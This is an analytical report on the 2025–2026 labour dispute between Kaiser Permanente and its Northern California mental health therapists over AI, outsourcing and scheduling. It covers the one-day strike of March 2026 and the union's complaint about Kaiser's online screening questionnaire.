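The clause probably has little effect on the screening system in the April complaint. It requires Kaiser to give notice of new technology and changes to existing technology, and Kaiser had been using Lucet's software for years. A major update could trigger that requirement, but the clause does not require Kaiser to return screening calls to licensed therapists.

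The contract also limits how the union can campaign on such matters. If the union believes the new model of care may put patients at risk, it must raise its concerns with Kaiser first. It may then take unresolved concerns to public authorities, but must keep to the facts and to the issues it has already raised. The union also agreed not to take any action intended to "undermine" Kaiser's efforts to change its models of care. Only the Southern contract contains these limits. In Northern California, where the existing contract was due to expire that September, Kaiser later refused to accept even the wording about assisting rather than replacing therapists, according to NUHW.

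## Contract talks over AI and the one-day strike of March 2026

Talks on a new contract for Kaiser's Northern California therapists opened on 8 July 2025, two months after their colleagues in Southern California had settled. The existing contract ran until 30 September. Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining begins in Northern California* (2025) described a "positive and respectful first day", but by 12 March 2026 the two sides had met 29 times and agreed only on minor points.

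NUHW and Kaiser each wanted the parts of the Southern contract that the other disliked. NUHW wanted the contract's wording on technology, which describes AI as a way to assist therapists rather than replace them. Kaiser wanted the freedom it had won in the South to change its model of care, and fewer limits on how managers fill therapists' schedules.

### From July to the 29th session

On 12 August, Kaiser offered raises totalling 17 percent over four years. Two weeks later it presented three proposals that dominated the rest of the talks. They would abolish the ratio of one new patient to five return appointments, change the rules on patient care time, and let Kaiser decide its model of care, including when to use outside providers. Kaiser's negotiators called the proposals the "KP Big 3", according to NUHW.

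The union had made its own workload proposals, which would have contractually committed Kaiser to following parity law and respecting therapists' clinical judgement. Kaiser rejected them, saying it was already accountable for complying with the law and did not need such terms in a union contract (Kaiser Permanente, 2025). The terms would have let the union take a breach to an arbitrator, whereas it would usually have to take a breach of the law to a regulator, which can be slow.

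Kaiser Permanente acknowledged in *Progress continues in NUHW bargaining sessions* (2025) that by mid-September NUHW had withdrawn some of these terms and moved from its original position on the ratio. But on 30 September, the day the contract expired, Kaiser presented its August terms again. NUHW called this "a declaration of war". The union also answered Kaiser's pay offer that day, asking for raises of 10, 7 and 6 percent, or nearly 25 percent compounded over three years. It suggested bringing in Mark Ghaly and Darrell Steinberg, who had mediated the Southern settlement. According to NUHW, Kaiser declined early in 2026, saying the sides were too far apart.

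The two sides settled some smaller matters. Associates would get three years instead of two and a half to obtain their licences, and Kaiser agreed to give therapists its safety plans and workplace violence policy. In its third comprehensive offer, on 27 February, Kaiser proposed raises of 17.5 percent over four years (Kaiser Permanente, 2026). Therapists in the South had won 20 percent over the same period. Neither side made a new proposal at the 29th bargaining session, six days before the strike.

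### Technology and "flexibility"

NUHW proposed its technology clause in the first week of talks, and Kaiser responded on 19 September. NUHW told members that Kaiser's version gave the company "sole discretion" to introduce any technology, even if this eliminated jobs. But Kaiser told staff in *NUHW bargaining sessions provide robust exchanges* (2025) that in the session it had reinforced its commitment to "communicating and discussing" technology that materially affected them.

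Both accounts could be accurate, since an employer can promise to discuss a change and still keep the right to make it. The Southern clause similarly provides for notice and a joint committee but gives the union no veto. In the North, Kaiser would not accept the acknowledgement that technology is not intended to replace therapists.

In early October, NUHW reported that Kaiser had shifted its position on technology somewhat. According to the union, Kaiser's negotiators said they had no immediate plans to replace therapists but wanted to keep the "flexibility" to do so in future. By November, Kaiser Permanente (2025) stood by a proposed letter indicating that new technology was "intended to support clinicians in their work". Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore over whether to rule out replacing therapists.

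Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker on the union's bargaining committee, described the impasse in KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist’s Job?*, broadcast in January. She said Kaiser's negotiators told the union they did not intend to replace therapists, but when it asked them to put that in the contract, they replied that they couldn't predict the future. Their answer was probably honest, but it also explains why the union wanted a written commitment.

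The AI clause in the Southern contract only states an intention, and an arbitrator might not treat it as a ban. Some therapists expected too much from it. Jess Metzinger, a Kaiser therapist quoted in KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, said the contract meant AI "would not be used to do any of the work of therapists".

Kaiser's public statements went further than its contract offer. Its message to staff on 16 March contained the heading "AI (artificial intelligence) cannot replace mental health clinicians". According to NUHW, the union put that sentence into its own proposal on 25 March, at the first session after the strike, and asked Kaiser to sign it. A week later, in *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), Kaiser argued that restrictive contract language was "simply not prudent or productive" because laws, technology and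 the science of mental health would all change.

This is a good argument against a list of prohibited uses, which could soon become outdated. It is much less convincing against a general statement of purpose that Kaiser had signed in Southern California only months earlier. Kaiser may have been withholding the wording until the Northern therapists accepted its terms on the model of care, as the Southern ones had. It may also have worried about how an arbitrator would read the sentence once AI could do more. Kaiser's messages to staff don't explain the change.

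### Layoffs and severance

Kaiser's model of care proposal included three months' pay and benefits for anyone who lost their job in a reduction in force. In October, Kaiser raised this to four months for people with at least 20 years' service. Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues during 16th session* (2025) presented the change as an improved benefit. NUHW also told its members about the change, but said the proposal allowed layoffs "as a result of sub-contracting".

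The severance terms are weak evidence of what Kaiser was planning, though the union later pointed to them as a sign of it. NUHW had also made a severance proposal, which it revised on 22 January, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026). Kaiser had agreed to the same three months' pay in Southern California.

On 16 March, two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that the layoff language the union cited had been in its contracts "for decades". It accused NUHW of "making assumptions" about the newer proposals on technology and the model of care. Kaiser said it had never had a reduction in force of mental health clinicians in Northern California, and cited its hiring figures as evidence that it was expanding that workforce.

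This record counts in Kaiser's favour, but it dates from a contract that Kaiser now wanted to change. NUHW said the existing contract did not allow Kaiser to replace union positions with outside providers, and that the new proposal would. The language on layoffs may well be decades old, but the proposal would give Kaiser more reasons to use it. A better argument for Kaiser is that it was struggling to find enough therapists, so it had little reason to dismiss the ones it had unless someone or something else could do their work more cheaply.

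Therapists can also lose work without losing their jobs. Marcucci-Morris explained in NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) that she was a triage clinician from 2019 until May 2025, when Kaiser moved her to other duties. She attributed the move to Kaiser's use of call-centre staff and an online questionnaire to take over screening. Kaiser can therefore truthfully say that it has laid off no therapists, even though the union is right that others now do work therapists used to do.

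### Outside providers

Kaiser argued that demand for mental health care was growing faster than the supply of clinicians, so it needed to combine its own staff with an outside network. The existing contract favoured internal staff over that network, according to NUHW, and Kaiser wanted to remove those terms. It also wanted to abolish a joint committee on the model of care. In October it offered temporary, single-subject committees instead, an idea the union thought "may have some merit".

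The two sides remained far apart on who would make the final decision. NUHW said Kaiser's proposal would give management the final say on clinical practice. It quoted one management representative as wanting "complete control" over Kaiser's programmes.

More outside care would help some patients, since someone facing a month's wait would probably prefer an outside therapist with an opening next week. But Leemore Federman, a therapist on the bargaining committee, told KQED (2026) that she worried contractors would not provide the integrated care Kaiser advertises. A Kaiser therapist can work closely with the patient's other Kaiser clinicians, which is harder for an outside therapist.

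Outsourcing also looks like a more immediate threat to therapists' jobs than AI. In March 2026, an outside therapist could already do a Kaiser therapist's whole job, while none of the AI tools Kaiser was using could. But in practice the two proposals overlapped. The union feared that if Kaiser could freely change its model of care, it could eliminate positions by using contractors, unlicensed staff or software.

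### New patients and returning ones

Kaiser had agreed to the one-to-five ratio in earlier contracts, and therapists saw it as a safeguard against long gaps in treatment. Kaiser said it was no longer necessary. It acknowledged that SB 221's limit on waits for return appointments had been hard to meet at first, but said a larger outside network now allowed it to exceed the legal requirements. It also said the ratio could delay appointments, and that its Southern California clinics did well without one.

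Kaiser has a point if return slots are going unused while new patients wait. Its other argument, that patients need different amounts of therapy, is weaker because the ratio applies to a therapist's schedule and does not limit each patient to five sessions. One patient can have ten return appointments and another none.

The union worried that without a ratio, managers would fill return slots with new patients. Suppose a therapist has 30 appointments a week, five for new patients and 25 for returning ones. If managers give three of the return slots to new patients, the therapist has eight new patients and 22 return appointments a week, and the average number of return visits per patient falls from five to fewer than three. NUHW said Kaiser's negotiators had confirmed that managers could make such changes without consulting the therapist.

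Whether the ratio was still needed depended on whether Kaiser had fixed its follow-up waits, and the DMHC had not yet published its follow-up survey. In its strike announcement, NUHW quoted Kaiser as acknowledging in the 2023 state settlement that "it lacks sufficient behavioral health providers", but that acknowledgment concerned an earlier period. Kaiser could reasonably argue that the ratio was redundant because the federal settlement barred it from letting first assessments crowd out follow-up appointments, but therapists could not enforce that rule themselves.

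### The seven hours

Therapists had struck for ten weeks in 2022, partly to raise patient care time to 20 percent of their available hours, or about seven hours a week. Kaiser said it would keep the 20 percent but change the definition. It argued that training and department meetings do not create a need for extra time away from patients, and that its proposal "simply closes that loophole". It expected patient care time to fall slightly in most cases.

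The 2022 contract does not appear to contain the loophole, because it already subtracts meetings and case consultation before calculating the 20 percent. In its two examples, a therapist with two hours of such duties gets 7.6 hours of patient care time, and a therapist with five hours gets 7.

NUHW said Kaiser wanted case consultation and required training to come out of the protected time instead. If all the duties in those examples came out of it, both therapists would start with eight protected hours, or 20 percent of a 40-hour week. The therapist with two hours of duties would have six left for notes and messages, and the one with five would have three. Kaiser's claim of a "small reduction" is therefore plausible for some therapists but not others.

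The proposal's other effects could matter more. According to the union, therapists would lose separate time to prepare for and write up group sessions, and managers could book appointments into patient care time without restriction. A 20 percent guarantee would mean little if managers could fill that time with appointments. NUHW warned that psychiatry therapists could see seven or eight patients a day, compared with about six under the 2022 terms if each appointment lasts an hour. Kaiser's April defence of the proposal does not address the proposed right to book these appointments.

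In August, Kaiser had said its approach was closer to the one it used "successfully" in Southern California. Therapists there were still guaranteed only two hours a week at the time, a term that had helped cause a 196-day strike. The better terms in their new contract did not take effect until November.

Natalie Rogers, who works in the emergency room at Kaiser's San Rafael hospital, recalled that therapists did unpaid paperwork in the evenings before the 2022 contract. "We love our patients but we don't want to work for free," she said in Claycord's *Kaiser Mental Health Care Workers Stage 1 Day Strike* (2026).

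### The AI that Kaiser was using

The public argument about AI covered several tools, some of which were not clearly AI at all.

| Tool | What it does | Status in spring 2026 | Work it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge | Records a session and drafts the clinical note | In use, optional | Writing the first draft of a note |
| E-visit | Scores an online questionnaire and recommends a next step | In use; Kaiser had not identified the technology behind it, according to the union | Some screening by triage clinicians |
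| Phone script | Tells call-centre staff what to ask new patients | In use; no evidence of machine learning | Much of the phone triage by clinicians |
| Limbic | Offers AI assistants for tasks such as patient intake | Under evaluation, not in use | Potentially, more of the intake process |

None of these tools was providing therapy at Kaiser. In its first strike announcement, the union, NUHW, quoted Sacramento therapist Raul Figueroa as saying that Kaiser "increasingly wants its patients to rely on chatbots." But KQED had reported in January that Kaiser had no therapy chatbot.

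The products of Limbic, a British company, come closest to what therapists feared. Kaiser told NPR it was considering Limbic's tools to help members access care. Limbic also makes a chatbot, Limbic Care, which offers patients techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy at any hour. Kaiser did not say it was considering the chatbot, but its interest in the company makes the union's worries about the next contract easier to understand, since a four-year contract signed in 2026 would have to cover whatever Kaiser adopted by 2030.

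Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. She saw documentation as a clear case where AI could help.

#### Recording therapy sessions

Of the AI tools, Abridge affects therapists' daily work most directly. It records the conversation with the patient and uses generative AI to produce a transcript and a draft note. When Kaiser Permanente (2024) announced the tool in August 2024, it said patients had to consent and clinicians would review each note before adding it to the medical record. Kaiser says both patients and clinicians can decline to use Abridge.

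Some therapists like AI scribes. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, called the draft notes "pretty darn good" in Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. She also found the transcripts useful when finishing her notes at the end of a busy day. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that she wanted AI to relieve clinicians of this kind of work, provided it did not invade patients' privacy too much.

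The time saved may be modest. In research cited by Proof News, Kaiser staff put the saving in Northern California at more than 15,700 hours over a year. Physicians there used the tool in about 2.6 million patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, the tool saved an average of less than half a minute per encounter.

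Abridge may save more time on therapy sessions than on most medical visits, because the sessions are longer. Metzinger, who doesn't use the tool, estimated the saving at five minutes a session. For a therapist with 30 sessions a week, that would add up to two and a half hours, about a third of the patient care time won in 2022. Therapists would have more time for messages and calls unless Kaiser filled those hours with appointments, which would give them two more patients a week and more notes to check. Two therapists told Proof News they feared that Kaiser would use the savings to increase caseloads. Whether Abridge eases therapists' workload therefore depends heavily on the rules for patient care time.

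Therapists also objected to the recording itself. Patients may say less if they know they are being recorded, and a leaked therapy transcript could do far more harm than a leaked blood pressure reading. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Marcucci-Morris said managers would not show the bargaining committee how Kaiser protected the recordings. Kaiser told American Community Media, which did the interviews for the article, that it kept recordings for no more than 14 days, complied with federal privacy law and did not use the data to train AI models. Abridge's general privacy policy allows it to use conversations with identifying details removed to develop products, but Kaiser told Proof News that Abridge did not train its models on Kaiser patients' data.

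The right to refuse may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues under investigation for late paperwork, said managers frequently recommended Abridge to them as a way to avoid further discipline. Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker in Southern California, said her own doctor told her the tool would be on instead of asking for her consent. She refused, and later changed doctors. These accounts come from two critics of the tool and don't show how common such pressure is.

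### The labour charge and the strike vote

The strike's legal basis was an unfair labor practice charge rather than any of these contract disputes. NUHW had filed the charge, accusing Kaiser of overhauling its triage system unilaterally, and called the strike in protest. KTVU's summary of the charge focuses on the phone line, where call-centre staff had replaced licensed clinicians. Marcucci-Morris told NPR that the strike was partly about "the erosion of licensed triage". The charge was still only an allegation, but if it was upheld, Kaiser could not permanently replace the strikers.

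Members voted from late January to 21 February. NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley* (2026) reported that 92 percent voted for a one-day strike. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning* noted that this was 92 percent of those who took part. The union's announcement gave no turnout. The vote ended just as a four-week strike by up to 31,000 other Kaiser workers in California and Hawaii was ending.

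### 18 March

The strike ran from 6 a.m. on Wednesday 18 March to 6 a.m. the next day. Therapists picketed Kaiser medical centres in Oakland, Sacramento, Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa. The California Nurses Association called more than 23,000 registered nurses out on a sympathy strike, and stationary engineers from Local 39 of the International Union of Operating Engineers joined them. In Oakland, several hundred people marched down Broadway to Kaiser's headquarters, some carrying signs reading "KAISER DON'T A.I."

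The number of strikers is usually given as 2,400, which is about the size of the whole bargaining unit. KQED more cautiously wrote "up to 2,400". Kaiser had asked therapists to confirm that they would come to work, but it is unclear how many did.

The effect on patients is also uncertain. Kaiser said its facilities were open but it might have to reschedule some appointments. If all 2,400 therapists had stayed out and each missed six appointments, the strike would have disrupted about 14,000 appointments. The real number was probably lower, since some therapists do other work and some may have crossed the picket line. Even for the ten-week strike in 2022, counts of cancelled appointments vary widely. NUHW gave a figure of 11,803, which it attributed to a state investigation, while press reports put the number at more than 100,000.

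#### Why only one day

Members had authorised only a one-day strike, so the union would have needed another vote to go further. NUHW did not explain in its announcements why it asked for a single day. It may have wanted to protest against the triage changes and pressure Kaiser without asking therapists to give up weeks of pay. Southern strikers had lost far more in wages than they gained in raises over the life of their contract. Bargaining was still under way, with sessions scheduled for 25 and 31 March. It is also much easier to ask 23,000 nurses to strike in sympathy for one day than for longer.

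Jacobin's *Mental Health Workers Fight for AI Protections in California* (2026) called the one-day strike a "practice" strike and said more action would probably follow. That is plausible, since NUHW's short strikes in 2018 and 2019 came before its long one in 2022.

### A strike over AI?

Many news outlets emphasized AI in their coverage of the strike. AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* reached readers far beyond California. The San Francisco Chronicle's headline, reproduced in KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*, called it simply a "Strike Over AI". Futurism presented it as a protest by workers who feared AI systems were replacing them.

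This emphasis came partly from the union. In its February announcement of the vote, NUHW listed AI last among its three main objections to Kaiser's contract proposals, after the patient care safeguards and layoffs. By the eve of the strike, its press release put AI at the top and the other two further down. The union's updates to members emphasized AI less. December's summary of the "KP Big 3" mentioned AI only as one possible cause of layoffs, while two of the three proposals were about therapists' schedules.

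The union had good reasons to emphasize AI in public. Few people outside Kaiser have an opinion on appointment ratios, but many worry about software taking over human work. Nurses had their own concerns about AI, which gave them a direct interest in a dispute that was otherwise about therapists' schedules. Adam Horwitz, a University of Michigan psychiatry professor who studies digital health, told KQED that companies often make decisions about AI privately, with little input from workers, which adds to mistrust.

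*Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (People's World, 2026) described the strike mainly as a defence of what therapists had won in 2022, with technology as a new challenge. Emma Olsen, a psychologist at Kaiser in Vallejo, told the paper that Kaiser would always find a new way around "the actual solution, which is just hiring more therapists", and she saw AI as the latest. This account fits the contract proposals better than the AI headlines do, although it gives less weight to the triage changes that were the strike's legal basis.

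Kaiser called the claim that it wanted to replace therapists with AI a "false narrative". It was right that it had laid off no therapists in the region and that AI was not providing therapy. But the labour charge was largely about unlicensed staff taking over triage. Kaiser's denial that AI makes care decisions does not address that, or explain why Kaiser refused to rule out replacing therapists in the future.

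Burleigh and Benson (2026) argued in *25,000 Kaiser healthcare workers carry out one-day strike*, published on the World Socialist Web Site, that unions use one-day protests to demoralise members who are ready for a longer struggle. They wanted workers themselves to organise an indefinite strike across Kaiser's unions, and criticised NUHW for keeping therapists at work while 31,000 colleagues were on strike that winter.

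The criticism of the strike's timing is serious, though there is no evidence that the union meant to demoralise anyone. Therapists walked out three weeks after the larger strike had ended, and a joint strike would have been much harder for Kaiser to manage. The larger strike produced tentative agreements with protections on AI, according to the union involved. NUHW's one-day strike brought no immediate concession. According to NUHW, when talks resumed on 25 March, Kaiser presented the same comprehensive offer it had made four weeks earlier and again declined mediation.

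## The online screening complaint and the unfinished contract, after March 2026

On 20 July 2026, four months after the one-day strike, NUHW complained to the DMHC and the US Department of Labor about the e-visit, the online half of Kaiser's new screening system. Kaiser had introduced it in Northern California in late 2023, shortly before moving phone screening to call-centre staff. Patients who think they have anxiety or depression fill in an online questionnaire, and software turns their answers into a recommendation. The union found no sign that anyone reads the answers first, whereas in phone screening a person hears them.

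### What the patient sees

NUHW (2026) documented the process with screenshots. A patient logs in to Kaiser's website, opens the e-visit tab and picks a symptom from a menu, where "Anxiety and Depression" comes just below "Acne". Kaiser offers e-visits for about 30 health concerns, according to CalMatters.

On the opening page, Kaiser tells patients that the e-visit is for non-urgent concerns only. It tells anyone with an emergency to call 911 or go to a hospital, and patients who have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms to call their local mental health clinic. Kaiser also warns that treatment decisions depend on the answers and "can be harmful" if patients answer inaccurately. Patients then confirm that they live in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist.

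The questionnaire has 15 questions on three pages. Each asks how often a problem has bothered the patient over the past two weeks. The four possible answers range from "not at all" (zero points) to "nearly every day" (three points). The first page has two questions about depression, on low mood and loss of interest, and two about anxiety. The second has six more about depression, covering sleep, energy, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and unusual slowness or restlessness. The third has five more about anxiety. The seven anxiety questions are the full GAD-7, a standard questionnaire, and the eight depression questions come from the nine-question PHQ-9.

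### Four test runs

Between 23 April and 8 June 2026, Kaiser members completed the e-visit four times for the union's complaint, each time giving answers that matched a different level of severity.

| Severity | Date | Depression score | Anxiety score | What the e-visit recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 8 June | 1 out of 6 (first page only) | 1 out of 6 (first page only) | Stress-management support, self-care apps or health education classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
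| Mild | 1 June | 7 out of 24 | 7 out of 21 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
| Moderate | 23 April | 14 out of 24 | 13 out of 21 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Severe | 5 June | 24 out of 24 | 21 out of 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another outside company, or therapy with Kaiser |

The results suggest that the software uses the scores to sort patients. NUHW objects to this partly because two people with nearly identical symptoms can fall on either side of a cut-off. That is a fair criticism of cut-offs in general, but here the testers on either side of the usual line between mild and moderate got the same recommendation. The depression cut-offs that changed the recommendation were somewhere between 1 and 7, and between 14 and 24. Four runs are too few to locate them exactly. They also can't show whether depression counts for more than anxiety, because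 the two scores rose together.

The tester with minimal symptoms could not get past the first page. Stopping there is arguably reasonable, since a diagnosis of major depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and the first page asks about both. But Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the social worker on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that people with depression commonly minimise their symptoms. A patient who does so in the first four answers may never see the other 11 questions, whereas a triage clinician could hear hesitation and ask again.

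The e-visit's recommendation also gave this tester the option of contacting the local clinic, so the union overstates the result when it says the e-visit "denied" them therapy. Missing contact details had been an issue in the federal settlement of February 2026, so Kaiser may have fixed that fault by the time of the test.

The tester with severe symptoms got the highest possible score on both questionnaires. The e-visit offered a choice of therapists but did not show how soon the first appointment would be or advise the tester to seek urgent care. Since no patient can score higher, the software probably never recommends an urgent appointment based on scores alone. Kaiser could answer that the opening page already directs urgent patients elsewhere. That direction helps only if patients recognise that their case is urgent, which is much of what a triage clinician used to decide for them.

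Kaiser's own therapists appear in only one of the four results. Patients with mild or moderate symptoms see a link to an outside company and the option "I do not want to book an appointment". If most e-visit users fall in that range, the tool mainly sends patients to Kaiser's outside network and keeps Kaiser's own appointments for the sickest. That could be a sensible way to use scarce therapists, and some patients may start treatment sooner. It also adds to the outsourcing that therapists were fighting in the contract talks, with software taking over the screening and outside therapists providing the treatment.

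Unlike the union's 2025 complaint about the phone line, this one doesn't describe any patients who were harmed. The four runs are useful evidence of how the e-visit behaves, but they don't show how often it sends real patients to the wrong place.

### The missing question

The union's list of the e-visit questions contains the first eight questions of the PHQ-9, so the one Kaiser left out is the ninth. It asks how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves.

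Omitting the question about suicidal thoughts does little harm to the depression score. Researchers often use an eight-item version without it, the PHQ-8, in surveys where nobody could respond to a report of suicidal thoughts. The PHQ-8 uses the same cut-offs and detects depression about as well as the full version. The union's complaint that Kaiser altered a validated questionnaire is therefore fairly weak with respect to depression.

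The complaint is much stronger on suicide risk, since the DMHC had already told Kaiser that clinicians should screen for it during triage. The department's February 2025 report cited a source that names the PHQ-9 as a suitable screening tool, but without its ninth question the PHQ-9 doesn't cover suicide. Even Kaiser's phone script includes a direct question for adult callers about thoughts of hurting themselves.

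Kaiser may have left the question out because asking it creates a duty to respond. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts at 3 a.m. and nobody reads the answer until 9 a.m., Kaiser has recorded a danger without acting on it. But software can stop the questionnaire as soon as a patient gives that answer and connect them to a clinician. The opening page instead relies on patients to read the warning, decide that it applies to them and call.

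The e-visit can also miss conditions that neither questionnaire covers. Tianna Lui, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, told KALW (*SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health*, 2026) that questionnaires cannot really show whether someone is manic. A patient with bipolar disorder who fills one in during a low period may look like any other patient with depression, although bipolar disorder is often treated differently. The warning about psychotic symptoms is similarly weak because people who have them may not know it.

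### Does a professional read the answers?

The union's complaint quotes a December 2025 article in which Kaiser wrote that a health care professional reviews e-visit answers and that members receive a reply within four hours, usually sooner. In the union's tests, the recommendation appeared within seconds of the last answer. NUHW says the timestamps on its screenshots prove that no clinician could have reviewed the answers first.

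Kaiser's article describes e-visits in general, which can end in a prescription or medical advice, so the mental health version may work differently. A clinician might also read the answers after the patient receives the recommendation. This could catch some mistakes, but by then the patient may already have booked with an outside company or given up on therapy.

Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland later told CalMatters that the e-visit does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that licensed professionals still make those decisions. She gave no further details about the technology. This does not settle the matter, because if Kaiser does not regard the recommendation as a clinical decision, her statement could be accurate even if no clinician reads the answers.

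The DMHC should be able to find out whether clinicians routinely review patients' answers. Kaiser tells patients that their answers become part of their electronic medical record, and medical record systems normally log who opens a file and when.

Howland also called the e-visit "an additional path to getting care — not the only path", and said patients can phone a live person at any point. This is a safeguard for patients who dislike the e-visit's recommendation, but new patients who phone Kaiser usually reach an unlicensed representative. A patient could therefore try both routes without speaking to anyone qualified to judge how urgent the case is.

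Kaiser also said, in Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands*, that it had developed the e-visit "with input from therapists and NUHW representatives". This is plausible, since the 2022 contract set up several joint committees on access to care in the year before the e-visit began. If Kaiser is right, some people on the union's side knew about the tool long before the complaint, though they may not have agreed to the result.

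### What the law says about software

The union's most novel legal claim rests on section 1367.01(k) of California's Health and Safety Code, which took effect in January 2025. It covers software that health plans use for utilisation review or utilisation management, the process of deciding whether to approve care. If a therapist asks a plan to cover 20 more sessions for a patient, the plan may use software to help review the request, but the software may not "supplant health care provider decision-making" or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may decide whether the patient needs the treatment, after considering the therapist's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances of the case.

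#### Is a questionnaire AI?

The section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A questionnaire that adds up points and looks up the total in a table probably does not meet this definition, at least in the ordinary sense of "infer". The e-visit may do more than this, but the test results are consistent with a simple table.

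However, the rule applies to "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". A fixed scoring rule is an algorithm, and the e-visit is software. Kaiser has responded to the complaint mainly by denying that the e-visit uses AI to make decisions, but the law would restrict what the tool can do even if it contained no AI.

#### Is a recommendation a coverage decision?

The union has a harder time showing that the e-visit performs utilisation management. Much of section 1367.01 covers requests from providers, and the rule on medical necessity refers to "the requesting provider's recommendation". In an e-visit, the patient seeks help without a requesting provider.

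NUHW argues that members cannot get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser, so a tool that gives some people a referral and others a list of apps controls access to care. The law's wording offers some support for this argument, because the section on the AI rule's scope mentions "requests for covered health care services" without saying who must make them, so a patient's request might count.

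Kaiser can reply that the e-visit doesn't turn anyone down. It offered therapy to three of the four testers and told the fourth how to contact a clinic. The complaint doesn't describe Kaiser refusing a patient's request for an in-person therapist because of a moderate score. Such a refusal would make the union's case much stronger.

#### Is it triage?

The union's older argument about triage looks more promising because it does not depend on treating the recommendation as a coverage decision. State law requires a qualified health professional to take part in triage. If the e-visit assesses how urgently patients need care, it does so without one.

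Patients confirm that their concerns are not urgent, but someone still has to check whether they are right. Kaiser could say that the e-visit involves no triage because patients have already given this confirmation. The union points out that patients who book an appointment may wait two weeks for a licensed clinician to assess them, and those who follow the advice to use an app may never be assessed.

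NUHW also argues that Kaiser is using the wrong criteria. State law requires a plan to use particular assessment tools when it decides a patient's level of mental health or addiction care. These tools consider several aspects of the patient's condition, and depression and anxiety scores cannot replace them. This argument again depends on whether the e-visit decides the level of care or only suggests it, though the difference may be small for a patient who is shown only one therapy option.

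The federal settlement's limits on questionnaire scores do not clearly help the union, because they leave therapy decisions to the treating clinician, and an e-visit user does not have one yet.

NUHW asked regulators to order Kaiser to stop and to penalise it more heavily because of its earlier violations. The DMHC confirmed in July that it was investigating. It told CalMatters that no union had previously complained about a health plan's use of algorithms and AI in behavioural health care. But NUHW had complained in April 2025 about Lucet, the scoring software Kaiser uses in Southern California. The department may have treated that complaint as one about unlicensed clerks.

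### A committee in place of a promise

The complaint came at a bad time for the contract talks. When the two sides met on 4 June for their 34th session, after a month's break, Kaiser proposed a joint committee of managers, therapists and union representatives to give "input and recommendations" on how it introduced and used AI in mental health care. Lionel Sims and Priya Smith, senior human resources executives at Kaiser's health plan and its Northern California medical group, told staff in *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (2026) that the union had rejected the idea outright and made no proposals of its own.

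Kaiser based the offer on an agreement from earlier in the year with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a coalition representing other Kaiser employees. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* calls this a "landmark" agreement to bring workers' views into decisions about AI. In an August message to therapists, Kaiser quoted MIT's description of the agreement as the "first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer" to give workers a voice in all phases of those decisions.

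A voice at every stage would be valuable, because workers who see a tool before Kaiser buys it can point out problems that would be expensive to fix later. A committee of therapists, for instance, might have asked why the e-visit had no question about suicide. But an employer can listen to workers at every stage and still replace them. Kaiser's and MIT's descriptions of the Alliance agreement emphasise participation and do not mention a promise to keep jobs.

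NUHW's Southern California contract includes both a joint committee and an acknowledgement that technology is not intended to replace therapists. According to the union, Kaiser was offering only the committee in Northern California. The committee would have addressed how Kaiser introduces AI, but not the replacement of therapists, the issue that had stalled the talks.

Rejecting the committee may still have been a mistake. The union could have accepted it and kept pressing for the acknowledgement, and the members might have learned more about the technology behind the e-visit. But accepting it would have let Kaiser say that it had resolved the AI issue, and Kaiser was already telling staff that the proposal addressed the union's concerns. If NUHW representatives did have input into the e-visit, as Kaiser says, the result is a reason to doubt that input alone is enough.

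The agreements with other unions have also caused some confusion about whether the therapists have a contract. Around 31,000 members of the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals (UNAC/UHCP) ratified theirs in March 2026, after their four-week strike that winter. UNAC/UHCP belongs to the Alliance, as Becker's Hospital Review's *31000 Kaiser workers end strike mental health clinicians back walkout* noted in February. Its contract does not cover the therapists and did not end their dispute. But Piedmont Exedra's *After multiple strikes, Kaiser workers ratify new contract, ending labor dispute* illustrated the news with photographs of the therapists' strike on 18 March, and one caption described that strike as part of a broader dispute that had ended with the new contract.

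### San Francisco takes a side

The union found more support among local politicians. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Motion No. M26-56* (2026), passed 11–0 on 30 June, called a hearing on how Kaiser's contract proposals might affect patients and therapists. The supervisors invited the chief executives of Kaiser's health plan and its Northern California medical group.

San Francisco, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 for more than 39,000 employees and retirees, according to KQED. Supervisor Chyanne Chen, who called the hearing, said Kaiser employees and patients had complained to her about its mental health care.

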